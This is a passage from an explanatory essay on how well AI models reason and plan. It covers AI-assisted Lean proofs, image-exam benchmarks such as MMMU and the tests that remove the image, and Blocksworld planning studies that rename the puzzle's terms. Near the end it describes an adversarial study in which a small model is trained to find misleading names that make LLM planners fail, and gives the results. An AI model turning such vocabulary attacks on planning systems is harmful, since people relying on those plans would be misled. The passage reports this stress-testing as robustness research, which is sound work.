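Still, the result doesn't establish a ceiling, because the models were small by the standards of the leading laboratories and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the outcome. Raising the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, though the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. In principle, practice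 on easier problems might raise the success rate on a hard one from almost zero to one in twenty, which would give the usual method enough successes to learn from.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "ability". Few people would say a student can solve a problem if they get it right once in 256 tries, especially if they can't tell which try was right. By that standard, training added a great deal. Pass@k matters more when a reliable checker is available, because the checker can pick out one correct answer among thousands.

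### Proofs of problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics has such a checker in Lean, a programming language for proofs whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. By late 2026, AI systems were using Lean on problems that no person had solved.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported progress on ten long-standing problems, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. On 6 October, the company released more than 370 further results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

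One of them was a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles where every variable must take one of a fixed set of colours. Each rule links two variables, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. The conjecture states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where no colouring satisfies more than a tiny fraction. It follows that, if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard technique on many optimisation problems.

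The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the conjecture for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which she called the paper "horribly written" and its central construction completely new and bizarre, "some alien craziness". A day after the release, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½, which tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a known estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification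 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept it.

Contamination can inflate an exam score, but these two problems had no answer to memorise. Lean also checks every step, not just the final answer, so a proof with 350 in place of 340 would fail. The steps in the finished proofs therefore depend on one another, regardless of what happened inside the model.

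A model could still have assembled a proof from known methods. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Torres's digest, says that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Combining that much material takes far more than matching surface features, but Moshkovitz's unfamiliar construction is stronger evidence of invention.

Another worry is that a laboratory can try many problems and announce only the ones that suit its model. This is less of a concern with the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people had named it in advance, more than any other problem, as the one to watch.

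OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it trained its model, so it is uncertain how much reinforcement learning with checkable answers helped. The method suits proofs very well, though, because Lean can check them automatically.

The evidence about planning is mixed. A proof has much the same formal structure as a plan, with the axioms as the starting state, each inference as an action with preconditions, and the theorem as the goal. But the Riemann proof also had a human planner, Alpöge, who spent months on it with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The single-prompt results of October are better evidence of what a model can organise by itself.

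Proof is also a kind of planning in which mistakes do no lasting harm. A failed attempt wastes only computation, and a proved lemma stays proved. In Blocks World terms, the actions add facts and never delete any, so the Sussman anomaly, where achieving one part of the goal interferes with another, can't arise. Moving blocks, booking trains and editing a company's database involve actions that can undo earlier work, so a model's record in mathematics is only indirect evidence of how it will handle such tasks.

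## MMMU: university exam questions with pictures

Most of the scores in the previous section come from text-only questions. The best-known exam for models that also take images is MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning). It appeared in late November 2023, just over a week before Google launched Gemini.

### What the exam contains

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 questions from university exams, quizzes and textbooks. (Xiang Yue, who led the team, is not the Yue of the pass@k study.) The questions cover 30 subjects in six disciplines: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. The team left out law and linguistics because it found too few suitable questions with pictures. The questions use 30 types of image, including charts, maps, paintings, medical scans, sheet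 music and chemical structures. About 94% of the questions are multiple-choice, usually with four options, and the rest ask for a short answer.

A program grades only the final answer. It searches the model's response for a letter, a number or a concluding phrase and compares what it finds with the answer key. If it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random. Guessing on every question scores about 24% on the 10,500 test questions and 22% on the 900 validation questions, which developers often use instead.

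The conference version, *MMMU* (2024), illustrates the skills involved with a question that shows three MRI images of the breast, one T1-weighted, one T2-weighted and one "subtraction" image, and asks what caused the finding in the left breast. A test-taker has to locate the abnormal patch by eye and judge how bright it is in each image. They also need to know that fat is bright on T1 and fluid on T2, and that a subtraction image shows which tissue has taken up an injected dye. They then have to infer the cause from what they see and know. For example, a patch that is bright on T1 but missing from the subtraction image is more likely to be fat or old blood than a tumour. This last step is reasoning, because the conclusion depends on each observation, but the chain is short and someone who didn't know the facts about MRI could not start it.

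Yue and colleagues had experts examine 150 wrong answers from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images. The experts attributed 35% of the errors to misreading the picture, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning.

### The scores and the students

GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the test questions, and Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models, scored 59%. GPT-4o reached 69.1% on the validation questions in May 2024. AI Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, lists 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 86% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus in April 2026.

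*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists a higher MMMU score, 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that number probably comes from a different test. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives scores for the successor exam, MMMU-Pro, but not for MMMU. The testing company Vals AI measured 88.84% for this model on a four-option version of MMMU-Pro (Vals AI, *MMMU Pro*, 2026). The best-supported top score on the original exam is therefore about 86%.

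Reports usually compare such scores with those of "human experts", given as 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%. The experts were 90 final-year university students, three for each subject, who answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject with textbooks but without the internet. The three figures are for the worst, middle and best students, presumably averaged over the subjects. One question on a 30-question paper is worth more than three percentage points, so the highest of three students' scores is partly due to luck. The 88.6% is therefore a generous estimate for a strong student with textbooks, and it is a poor guide to how a practising radiologist would do on the medical questions.

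### Taking the picture away

An exam with pictures tests a model's vision only if answering the questions requires the pictures. The standard check is to ask the questions without the images. In 2023 Yue and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the text of MMMU's test questions, and it scored 33.8%, about ten percentage points above guessing.

Later models do much better. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice validation questions without the image. They counted refusals as wrong and allowed it at most ten tokens, too few to write out any working. Some of those answers were lucky. If GPT-4o knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, then

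$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}=0.523,\qquad k\approx 0.36$$

so on this rough model it could answer more than a third of the questions with neither picture nor working.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this happens. A question asks for the five stages of infection by a bacteriophage, a virus that attacks bacteria, as labelled in a figure. Each option assigns the stages to the letters A to E in a different order. A text-only model, Llama-3-70B, replied that it could not see the image but that the first option matched the usual sequence. That option was correct, and the picture would have been needed only if the figure's letters did not follow the order of the stages.

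Knowledge of this kind may explain the blind scores, but so may accidental patterns in the questions. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". To separate the two explanations, Brown and colleagues trained a small text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, then scored it on the remaining fifth. This training raised the score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench but lowered it by 0.7 points on MMMU. MMMU therefore had little pattern for the model to learn, and the researchers attribute the blind success mostly to knowledge from pretraining.

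This experiment can't rule out memorised exam questions, which would also count as knowledge. The MMMU team asked its collectors to prefer questions whose answers were not printed next to them, but the questions came from textbooks and the web. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) points out that researchers can only look for contamination in exams of this kind afterwards.

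MMStar, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to ensure that questions required the image. Its designers took questions from existing benchmarks, removed those that language models answered correctly without the image, and chose the final set by hand. The filtering worked on the small model that Brown and colleagues used, which scored 24.2% on MMStar without images, while guessing would score 25%. Training on the other questions added only 5.4 points.

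Most exams have not been filtered this way. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five of the cheaper recent models the questions from 18 picture benchmarks without the images, eight times per question. The models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. The researchers then removed the questions that were too easy without the image, those that nearly every model answered correctly with it, and those with faulty answer keys or wording. Only 15.7% of the MMMU questions remained.

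Two newer exams modelled on MMMU give different results. *VMMU* (2025) uses Vietnamese questions and *KMMMU* (2026) Korean ones:

| Exam | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VMMU* | Average of proprietary models | 72.7% | 51.5% |
| *KMMMU* | Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 20.4% |
| *KMMMU* | GPT-5 Mini | 21.3% | 9.8% |

On the Vietnamese exam, the models answer many questions correctly from the text alone. Gemini 3 Pro scores 64.0%, compared with 25.9% for guessing. The Korean exam depends more on its images.

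A benchmark can consist almost entirely of questions that need the picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has 522 tasks about photographs and video, such as judging whether a musician could reach the conductor without standing up. The paper reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the images and video removed, passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three. Most of those 67 passes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

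Lucky guesses can also distort the test of whether a question needs its image. Some researchers call a question solvable without the image if any one of several models gets it right. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) applied this rule to real-image questions with five models and flagged 61% of the multiple-choice ones. Five models guessing independently would have flagged 70%. Repeated attempts and averages, as in *MMGist*, avoid this problem.

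Removing the image also changes the form of the question, and a model may refuse or answer differently for that reason alone. *ASTERISM* (2026), a study of questions with two to six images, replaces hidden images with plain grey ones of the same size. It found that even on questions that need several images, most wrong answers match an answer the model gives when it sees only one image. A score well above the blind score therefore shows that the model uses the pictures, but not that it has combined all the evidence in them.

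### A harder version

The MMMU team responded with MMMU-Pro, released in September 2024. Yue and colleagues gave the questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped any question that at least three of the models got right more than half the time. They drew 60 questions per subject from the remainder and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o proposed the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people checked them in two rounds. The reviewers removed 70 weak questions, leaving 1,730. Annotators also made a second copy of each question as a screenshot or photograph that includes the question text, so the model receives no separate text.

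| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU, validation | 69.1% | 68.3% | 22.1% |
| Filtered, four options | 64.7% | 63.7% | 24.9% |
| Filtered, up to ten options | 54.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% |
| Question inside the image | 49.7% | 48.0% | 12.4% |

The official score is the average of the last two rows. Across the models tested, it was 16.8 to 26.9 points below the score on the original exam.

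The filter lowered GPT-4o's score only slightly, while the extra options lowered it by 10.7 points. Simple guessing would explain about half of that drop: if GPT-4o knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 64.7% with four options and about 59% with ten. The other five points suggest that it had been ruling out weak options, which is harder when there are nine wrong ones. GPT-4o could copy out the text in the screenshots with 92% accuracy, and telling it to do so first made almost no difference, so reading the text was not the main difficulty.

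Yue and colleagues estimated the human baseline from students' answers to the original questions, without having anyone sit the new exam. They assumed that students who had written out their working would still be right with ten options, and replaced answers without working with a random choice. They also assumed that putting the text inside the image makes no difference to people. This gave 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4% for the worst, middle and best students. These estimates are plausible, but they are weak evidence for any claim that a model has passed the best humans by a point or two.

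Scores have since recovered. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or 84.6% with tools, compared with about 52% for GPT-4o in 2024. Vals AI has itself tested a longer series of models on the easier four-option version: GPT-4o scored 64.0%, o1 77.4%, GPT-5 81.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 87.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1 90.6% in September 2026. The top twelve models are within three points of one another, and the standard deviation of a score is about one point. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the benchmark is saturated.

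### Reasoning, but hardly any planning

Writing out steps helps on these questions, most of all in subjects where one would expect reasoning to matter. In the MMMU-Pro study, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 14.5 points in technology and engineering, 8.2 in science and only 1.6 in art and design. It also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the ten-option version from 42.7% to 55.0%.

Training a model to reason at length adds less on MMMU than in mathematics. From GPT-4o to o1, the score on the AIME mathematics competition rose by 65 points, while the MMMU score in Vals AI's series rose by 13. GPT-4o had less room to improve on MMMU, and the testers had asked both models to think step by step. Still, the gains were also small when the same model was tested with and without extended thinking, at 3.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, though Grok 4 Fast gained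 9.4.

A high MMMU score is therefore good evidence that a model has broad knowledge and can apply it to a picture in a few steps, but weaker evidence that it can reason about unfamiliar pictures. Among the questions Yuan and colleagues kept after filtering, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 70.2% of those from MMMU and MMMU-Pro but only 40.4% of the visual logic puzzles, which came from other benchmarks and rely less on knowledge.

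MMMU hardly tests planning. The model gives one answer per question, so it never has to choose an action that changes what it can do next. The bacteriophage question requires putting five events in order, but the order is a textbook fact, and the model doesn't have to work out which step makes the next one possible. Even a question about a schedule or a route would usually list the candidate answers, so the model would only have to check finished plans. A fair test of planning has to make the model produce the plan itself, as the block-stacking tasks do.

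## Stacking blocks and other formal planning tasks

GPT-4 failed most block-stacking tasks in 2023. By 2026, one language model was solving more formal planning tasks than the best conventional planner. People have argued about whether the models work out their plans or recall similar ones, and both sides rely heavily on the renaming test.

### Writing a task so that a program can check it

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, splits a task into two files. The domain file lists the kinds of fact that can be true and the actions available. The task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. In Blocksworld, the PDDL version of Blocks World, the action of putting down a block looks like this:

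```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (ontable ?ob) (clear ?ob) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

Here `?ob` stands for any block. The agent may put a block down only while holding it. Afterwards the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty. The last line deletes the fact that the hand is holding the block. A planning program needs no other information about putting things down, and the file includes no explanation of what a hand or a table is.

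Many studies check plans with a program called VAL, which runs through the actions in order and then tests the goal. In the three-block task from the first section, C sits on A, B is beside them, and the goal is A on B on C. If a model's plan begins with "pick up A", VAL rejects it because A must be clear and C is on top of it. The model gets no credit for the remaining steps, even if they are sensible.

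### The same task in other words

*PlanBench* includes a disguised version of these tasks called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of facts and actions with misleading English words. The three-block task changes as follows:

| | Ordinary wording | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A | c craves a |
| | A and B are on the table | planet a, planet b |
| | B and C are clear | province b, province c |
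| | The hand is empty | harmony |
| Goal | A is on B, B is on C | a craves b, b craves c |
| First two actions | Unstack C from A, put down C | Feast c from a, succumb c |

The rules use the new names too. "Succumb" requires "pain" to be true of an object, then makes "pain" false and "province", "planet" and "harmony" true, so it is the put-down action above under another name. The same six-action plan solves both versions. *PlanBench* also has a version that uses random strings of letters and digits as names.

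The idea came from Drew McDermott, who added renamed tasks to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs were general. A conventional planner treats names as labels, so renaming does not affect it.

### GPT-4 and o1-preview

The Blocksworld part of *PlanBench* has 600 tasks with three to five blocks. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave these tasks to GPT-4 in plain English. Given only the rules and the task, GPT-4 solved 210. It solved one of the 600 in the version with misleading words and none in the version with random strings. With a worked example in the prompt, it solved 26 and 12 of these. When the example also gave the state before and after every action, GPT-4 solved 54 of the tasks with misleading words, but still only 214 of the ordinary ones.

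The researchers also gave 50 people one ordinary task each. Thirty-nine found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although nobody had asked for the shortest plan. The participants saw only the ordinary wording, so the study doesn't show how much renaming would hurt people's performance.

GPT-4 had trouble with more than choosing actions. In another *PlanBench* test, it had to give the state resulting from a sequence of legal actions, which requires no search. It was right 31.8% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues also rechecked GPT-4's plans under lenient rules that ignored all preconditions and never deleted a fact. About 39% of the plans still didn't reach the goal.

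*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview on the same 600 tasks a week after the model came out in September 2024. It solved 97.8% in ordinary wording, compared with 62.6% for the best chat model. With misleading words it solved 52.8%, and no chat model reached 5%. Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so the researchers also made up new random strings to rule out contamination, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of that version. They also switched from English to PDDL for it, so the names may not account for all of the drop.

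o1-preview still failed most larger tasks. It solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary tasks that had 6 to 20 blocks and whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 actions, and most of those it solved had shorter plans. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had limited how long this early version could reason, in which case the figure would underestimate what the method could do.

### Kambhampati's argument and the external checker

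Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, co-authored all these studies. He argues that ordinary chat models work by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles responses to similar requests in their training data. On this view, a plan from such a model will usually look plausible, but nothing ensures that each action is possible after the previous ones.

The 2023 paper separates two parts of planning: knowing what actions exist and what they do, and choosing and ordering them so that they don't interfere with each other. Web text contains a lot of information about the first, and many everyday requests, such as a request for a wedding plan, hardly test the second. People also tend to judge such plans generously, because nobody executes them line by line.

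Kambhampati's group proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan, an external checker looks for errors, and the model tries again with the list of errors. If the checker is sound, no invalid plan gets through, but the loop may end without a plan if the model never suggests a valid one. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 tasks that GPT-4 had failed from each of Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld and Logistics, a puzzle about moving packages by truck and plane. They allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checker called VAL. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld tasks, in an average of 3.7 rounds, and 35 of the Logistics tasks, but only 5 of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks.

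GPT-4's plans were also useful as starting points for LPG, a planner that works by repairing a flawed plan. LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from an empty plan and 8.9 when it started from GPT-4's. When the problems used the misleading words, GPT-4's plans gave no advantage over an empty one. Both results fit Kambhampati's account, since the model's suggestions were good only where the words were familiar.

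When researchers gave GPT-4 the dictionary for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary terms, it scored 10%, compared with its usual 35%. This result is harder to explain by unfamiliar words alone, because a model that could combine steps would translate the task, solve it, and translate the plan back, so it should have come close to 35%.

The group changed its description when o1 appeared, calling it an "approximate reasoner". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) suggested using such models in LLM-Modulo as better but still fallible generators. The claim about retrieval was therefore always about chat models, and the group stopped applying it to reasoning models as soon as it had tested one. The case for a checker doesn't depend on that claim. It holds as long as a model sometimes makes mistakes and a wrong plan has serious consequences.

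Cost was another argument for conventional tools. o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 tasks. Fast Downward, a free planner running on a personal computer, solved all 600 tasks in about a quarter of a second each.

A language model can also write the PDDL and leave the search to a planner. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do this and returned error messages to it when the planner failed. With the planner, the model solved 87.3% of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks. Much larger models that wrote plans directly solved 82.0% (GLM-5), 60.5% (Claude 4.6), 43.3% (DeepSeek-R1) and 6.2% (GPT-5.2).

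The comparison is useful for someone choosing a system, but it doesn't compare the models' own planning, because Fast Downward did the searching for the small model. GPT-5.2's score is also suspiciously low, since o1-preview had solved more than half of these tasks in 2024. GPT-5.2 most likely ran with little or no reasoning. These exact tasks have been public for years, so their presence in training data may have raised the score of any of the newer models.

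### Planning a trip

TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, tests a more familiar kind of planning. The model looks up information in six travel databases and writes an itinerary for several days. *TREK* (2026), a later travel benchmark, describes three kinds of requirement: environmental constraints, which come from what the databases offer, commonsense constraints, and hard constraints such as a budget. An itinerary passes only if it meets all of them, and GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the time. Some failures could be conversion errors, because GPT-4-Turbo also converted each free-form itinerary into a structured table before the scripted checks. All-or-nothing scoring also lowers results sharply. A model that meets each of ten independent requirements 92% of the time will meet all ten only 43% of the time. On *PlanningBench* (2026), a separate test of planning under many constraints, GPT-5.4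 met 92.35% of the individual requirements on average but met all of a task's requirements on only 63.17% of tasks. That is still far better than GPT-4-Turbo's 0.6% on TravelPlanner, though the tasks were different.

### Language models against the best planners

Corrêa and colleagues set much larger tasks than *PlanBench*. They took eight kinds of puzzle from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 actions. The other puzzles are:

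- Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies
- Floortile: robots paint a pattern on floor tiles
- Miconic: a lift takes passengers to their floors
- Rovers: planetary rovers collect samples and send back data
- Sokoban: an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back
- Spanner: an agent collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts
- Transport: vehicles deliver packages across a road network

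Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other puzzles and a short checklist. It had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL checked its plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The researchers also ran three conventional planners on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The best was Scorpion Maidu, which had won the 2023 competition's track for finding any valid plan.

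Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, Scorpion Maidu 234 and GPT-5 205. Among the older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none. The researchers then replaced every name, including object names, with random strings. Gemini solved 231 of the renamed tasks, GPT-5 152 and GPT-4.1 none.

| Puzzle (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
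| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. On the other six puzzles, Scorpion Maidu solved more tasks, 181 to 156. Someone who knew which of the three planners was best at each puzzle could have solved 253 tasks without a language model. The overall gap between Gemini and Scorpion Maidu is also small for a test with one attempt per task. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks after renaming than before, and the random names are very unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few tasks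 are probably due to chance. Gemini rivals the best planners, but whether it beats them depends on which puzzles are in the test.

In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the strategy of first putting every block on the table. The planners are general programs without this strategy built in, so part of Gemini's advantage comes from knowledge of the puzzle. Even so, following the strategy with a hundred blocks takes hundreds of consecutive actions without a mistake, and GPT-4 usually failed with five blocks.

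The renaming did not always disguise the puzzles. Gemini's chains of thought show that it often identified them from the structure of the rules alone. For example, it recognised Sokoban from a grid on which something pushes something else, although every name was a random string. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

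Gemini could have solved the recognised puzzles with methods it had learned under their ordinary names, so its success on them is weak evidence of planning from the rules. The four it did not recognise are a better test. If Gemini depended on recognising a puzzle, renaming should have hurt it most on these four. Instead, its total fell by seven on both sets, from 141 to 134 on the unrecognised four and from 104 to 97 on the recognised four.

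This is good evidence that recognition doesn't explain most of Gemini's success, though it relies on the chains of thought being complete. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) that the chains Google shows Gemini users are only summaries. A model might also use a familiar method without naming the puzzle.

The language models used far more computing resources than the planners. Each planner ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory just to run. Corrêa and colleagues don't give a price per task, but they put the difference in energy at several orders of magnitude. Renaming increased the computation further, because Gemini wrote much longer chains of thought on the renamed tasks and sometimes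 hit its limit of 65,536 tokens. For a task already written in PDDL, a conventional planner is the sensible first choice. A language model is more attractive when the task exists only as a description in English.

### Shorter plans and a deeper disguise

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they consider conventional planners still clearly ahead at finding the shortest one. Bohnet's team at Google DeepMind looked at plan length with Gemini 3 Pro. They built Blocksworld tasks in which each goal block starts in a separate tower, usually under other blocks. The shortest plan then has a simple formula, where *T* is the set of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*:

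$$C=\sum_{b\in T}2\cdot\text{depth}(b)+2(|T|-1)$$

Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and stacking each goal block after the first takes two more. In one task, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

They also rewrote every task as a puzzle about a graph, a network of nodes joined by arrows. The table became a root node, each tower a chain of nodes leading away from it, and the hand a "transfer node" that can hold one node at a time. Unstacking a block became detaching a node with no outgoing arrows. This hides the original task more thoroughly than renaming does, because it also changes how the rules are expressed. For example, "clear", a separate fact in the original, becomes a property of the arrows.

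Gemini solved ordinary versions with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA, one of the planners that Corrêa and colleagues used, stopped solving them at about 25. On the graph versions, Gemini failed occasionally from about 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150. Its chain of thought grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per action. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model simulates the task step by step, but they concede that it could also be applying a fixed pattern repeatedly.

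The result on plan length is less clear. The paper describes Gemini's successful plans as almost as short as possible. But it also reports that Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks in this series and only 21% with a shortest plan, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Shortest plans are easy to find for these tasks in any case, because clearing the goal blocks and then stacking them is always optimal. The tasks have none of the overlapping deadlocks that make shortest plans hard to find in general. On tasks with two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini's valid plans were typically 25–35% too long.

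### Two studies in which renaming still did damage

In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues reported that renaming had a much larger effect than Corrêa and colleagues had found for Gemini. They gave one model 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the names of facts and actions with meaningless ones. The model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three-quarters and 40.0% with all of them. It gave an answer for every task, so the whole drop came from malformed or impossible actions.

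The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an open chat model that could write at most 2,048 tokens, 1/32 of the limit that Gemini sometimes reached. The tasks had at most eight blocks, and each could be solved in ten actions or fewer. Debnath and colleagues lacked the resources to test the leading models and make no claims about them.

Their estimate is also imprecise, since the fall is from 27 tasks to 16. In another experiment, with different samples of 40 tasks, the same model solved 30% in ordinary wording and 35% in Mystery Blocksworld. The progressive renaming is the better evidence because it used the same 40 tasks throughout, but the second result shows how much scores can vary between small samples.

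Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, went further in November by searching for the names that most impair planning. They trained a small language model to propose new vocabularies, using the same reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. The small model was rewarded when the planning model failed, and rewarded further for names far in meaning from the originals. They used a conventional solver to confirm that every renamed task still had a solution.

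The tasks, written in English, were easy: walking to an object on a grid, fetching a key to unlock a door, and *PlanBench*'s Blocksworld. These are the success rates when the model answered in one go:

| Task | Model | Original names | Random English words | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
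| | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

An external checker helped, but even with up to three attempts and a list of errors after each, DeepSeek-R1 solved only 27% of the door tasks, compared with 76% of the Blocksworld tasks with optimised names.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the misleading names meant. It recovered most of the original meanings, even for the vocabularies that had hurt performance most. When the researchers rewrote the tasks using its translations, R1 planned well again, whereas GPT-4 had gained little from a complete dictionary in the earlier experiment. R1 had the knowledge and planning ability the task needed, but often failed to translate the names before it started planning.

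### How far the models explain the disagreement

Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by model. The last column below gives the share of its original successes that each model lost when random or meaningless names replaced the ordinary ones.

| Study | Model | Tasks | Original names | Renamed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) | GPT-4 | 3–5 blocks | 35% | 0% | 100% |
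| Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) | o1-preview | 3–5 blocks | 97.8% | 37.3% | 62% |
| Debnath and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-72B | Up to 8 blocks | 67.5% | 40.0% | 41% |
| Obadinma and Zhu | DeepSeek-R1 | *PlanBench* Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 37% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Eight puzzles, up to 477 blocks | 44% | 26% | 41% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | GPT-5 | Same | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | 68% | 64% | 6% |

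DeepSeek-R1 lost a similar share in the two studies that tested it, although the tasks were very different, so Corrêa and colleagues don't contradict Obadinma and Zhu about R1. They also tested stronger models, which lost less.

Task size can't explain the disagreement, because Gemini lost least on some of the largest tasks and Qwen lost a good deal on some of the smallest. The limit on output probably matters more, since a model needs more output if it has to keep checking what each name means.

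Optimised names come close to the worst case, because the search kept whatever caused failures, whereas random names test how a model handles an arbitrary unfamiliar vocabulary. R1's 14% on the door task is therefore not a fair estimate of how it would do with an ordinary unfamiliar vocabulary, but it matters if someone might choose the names to mislead the model. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear whether the strongest models in Corrêa's study would withstand such names.

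### What a renaming test can establish

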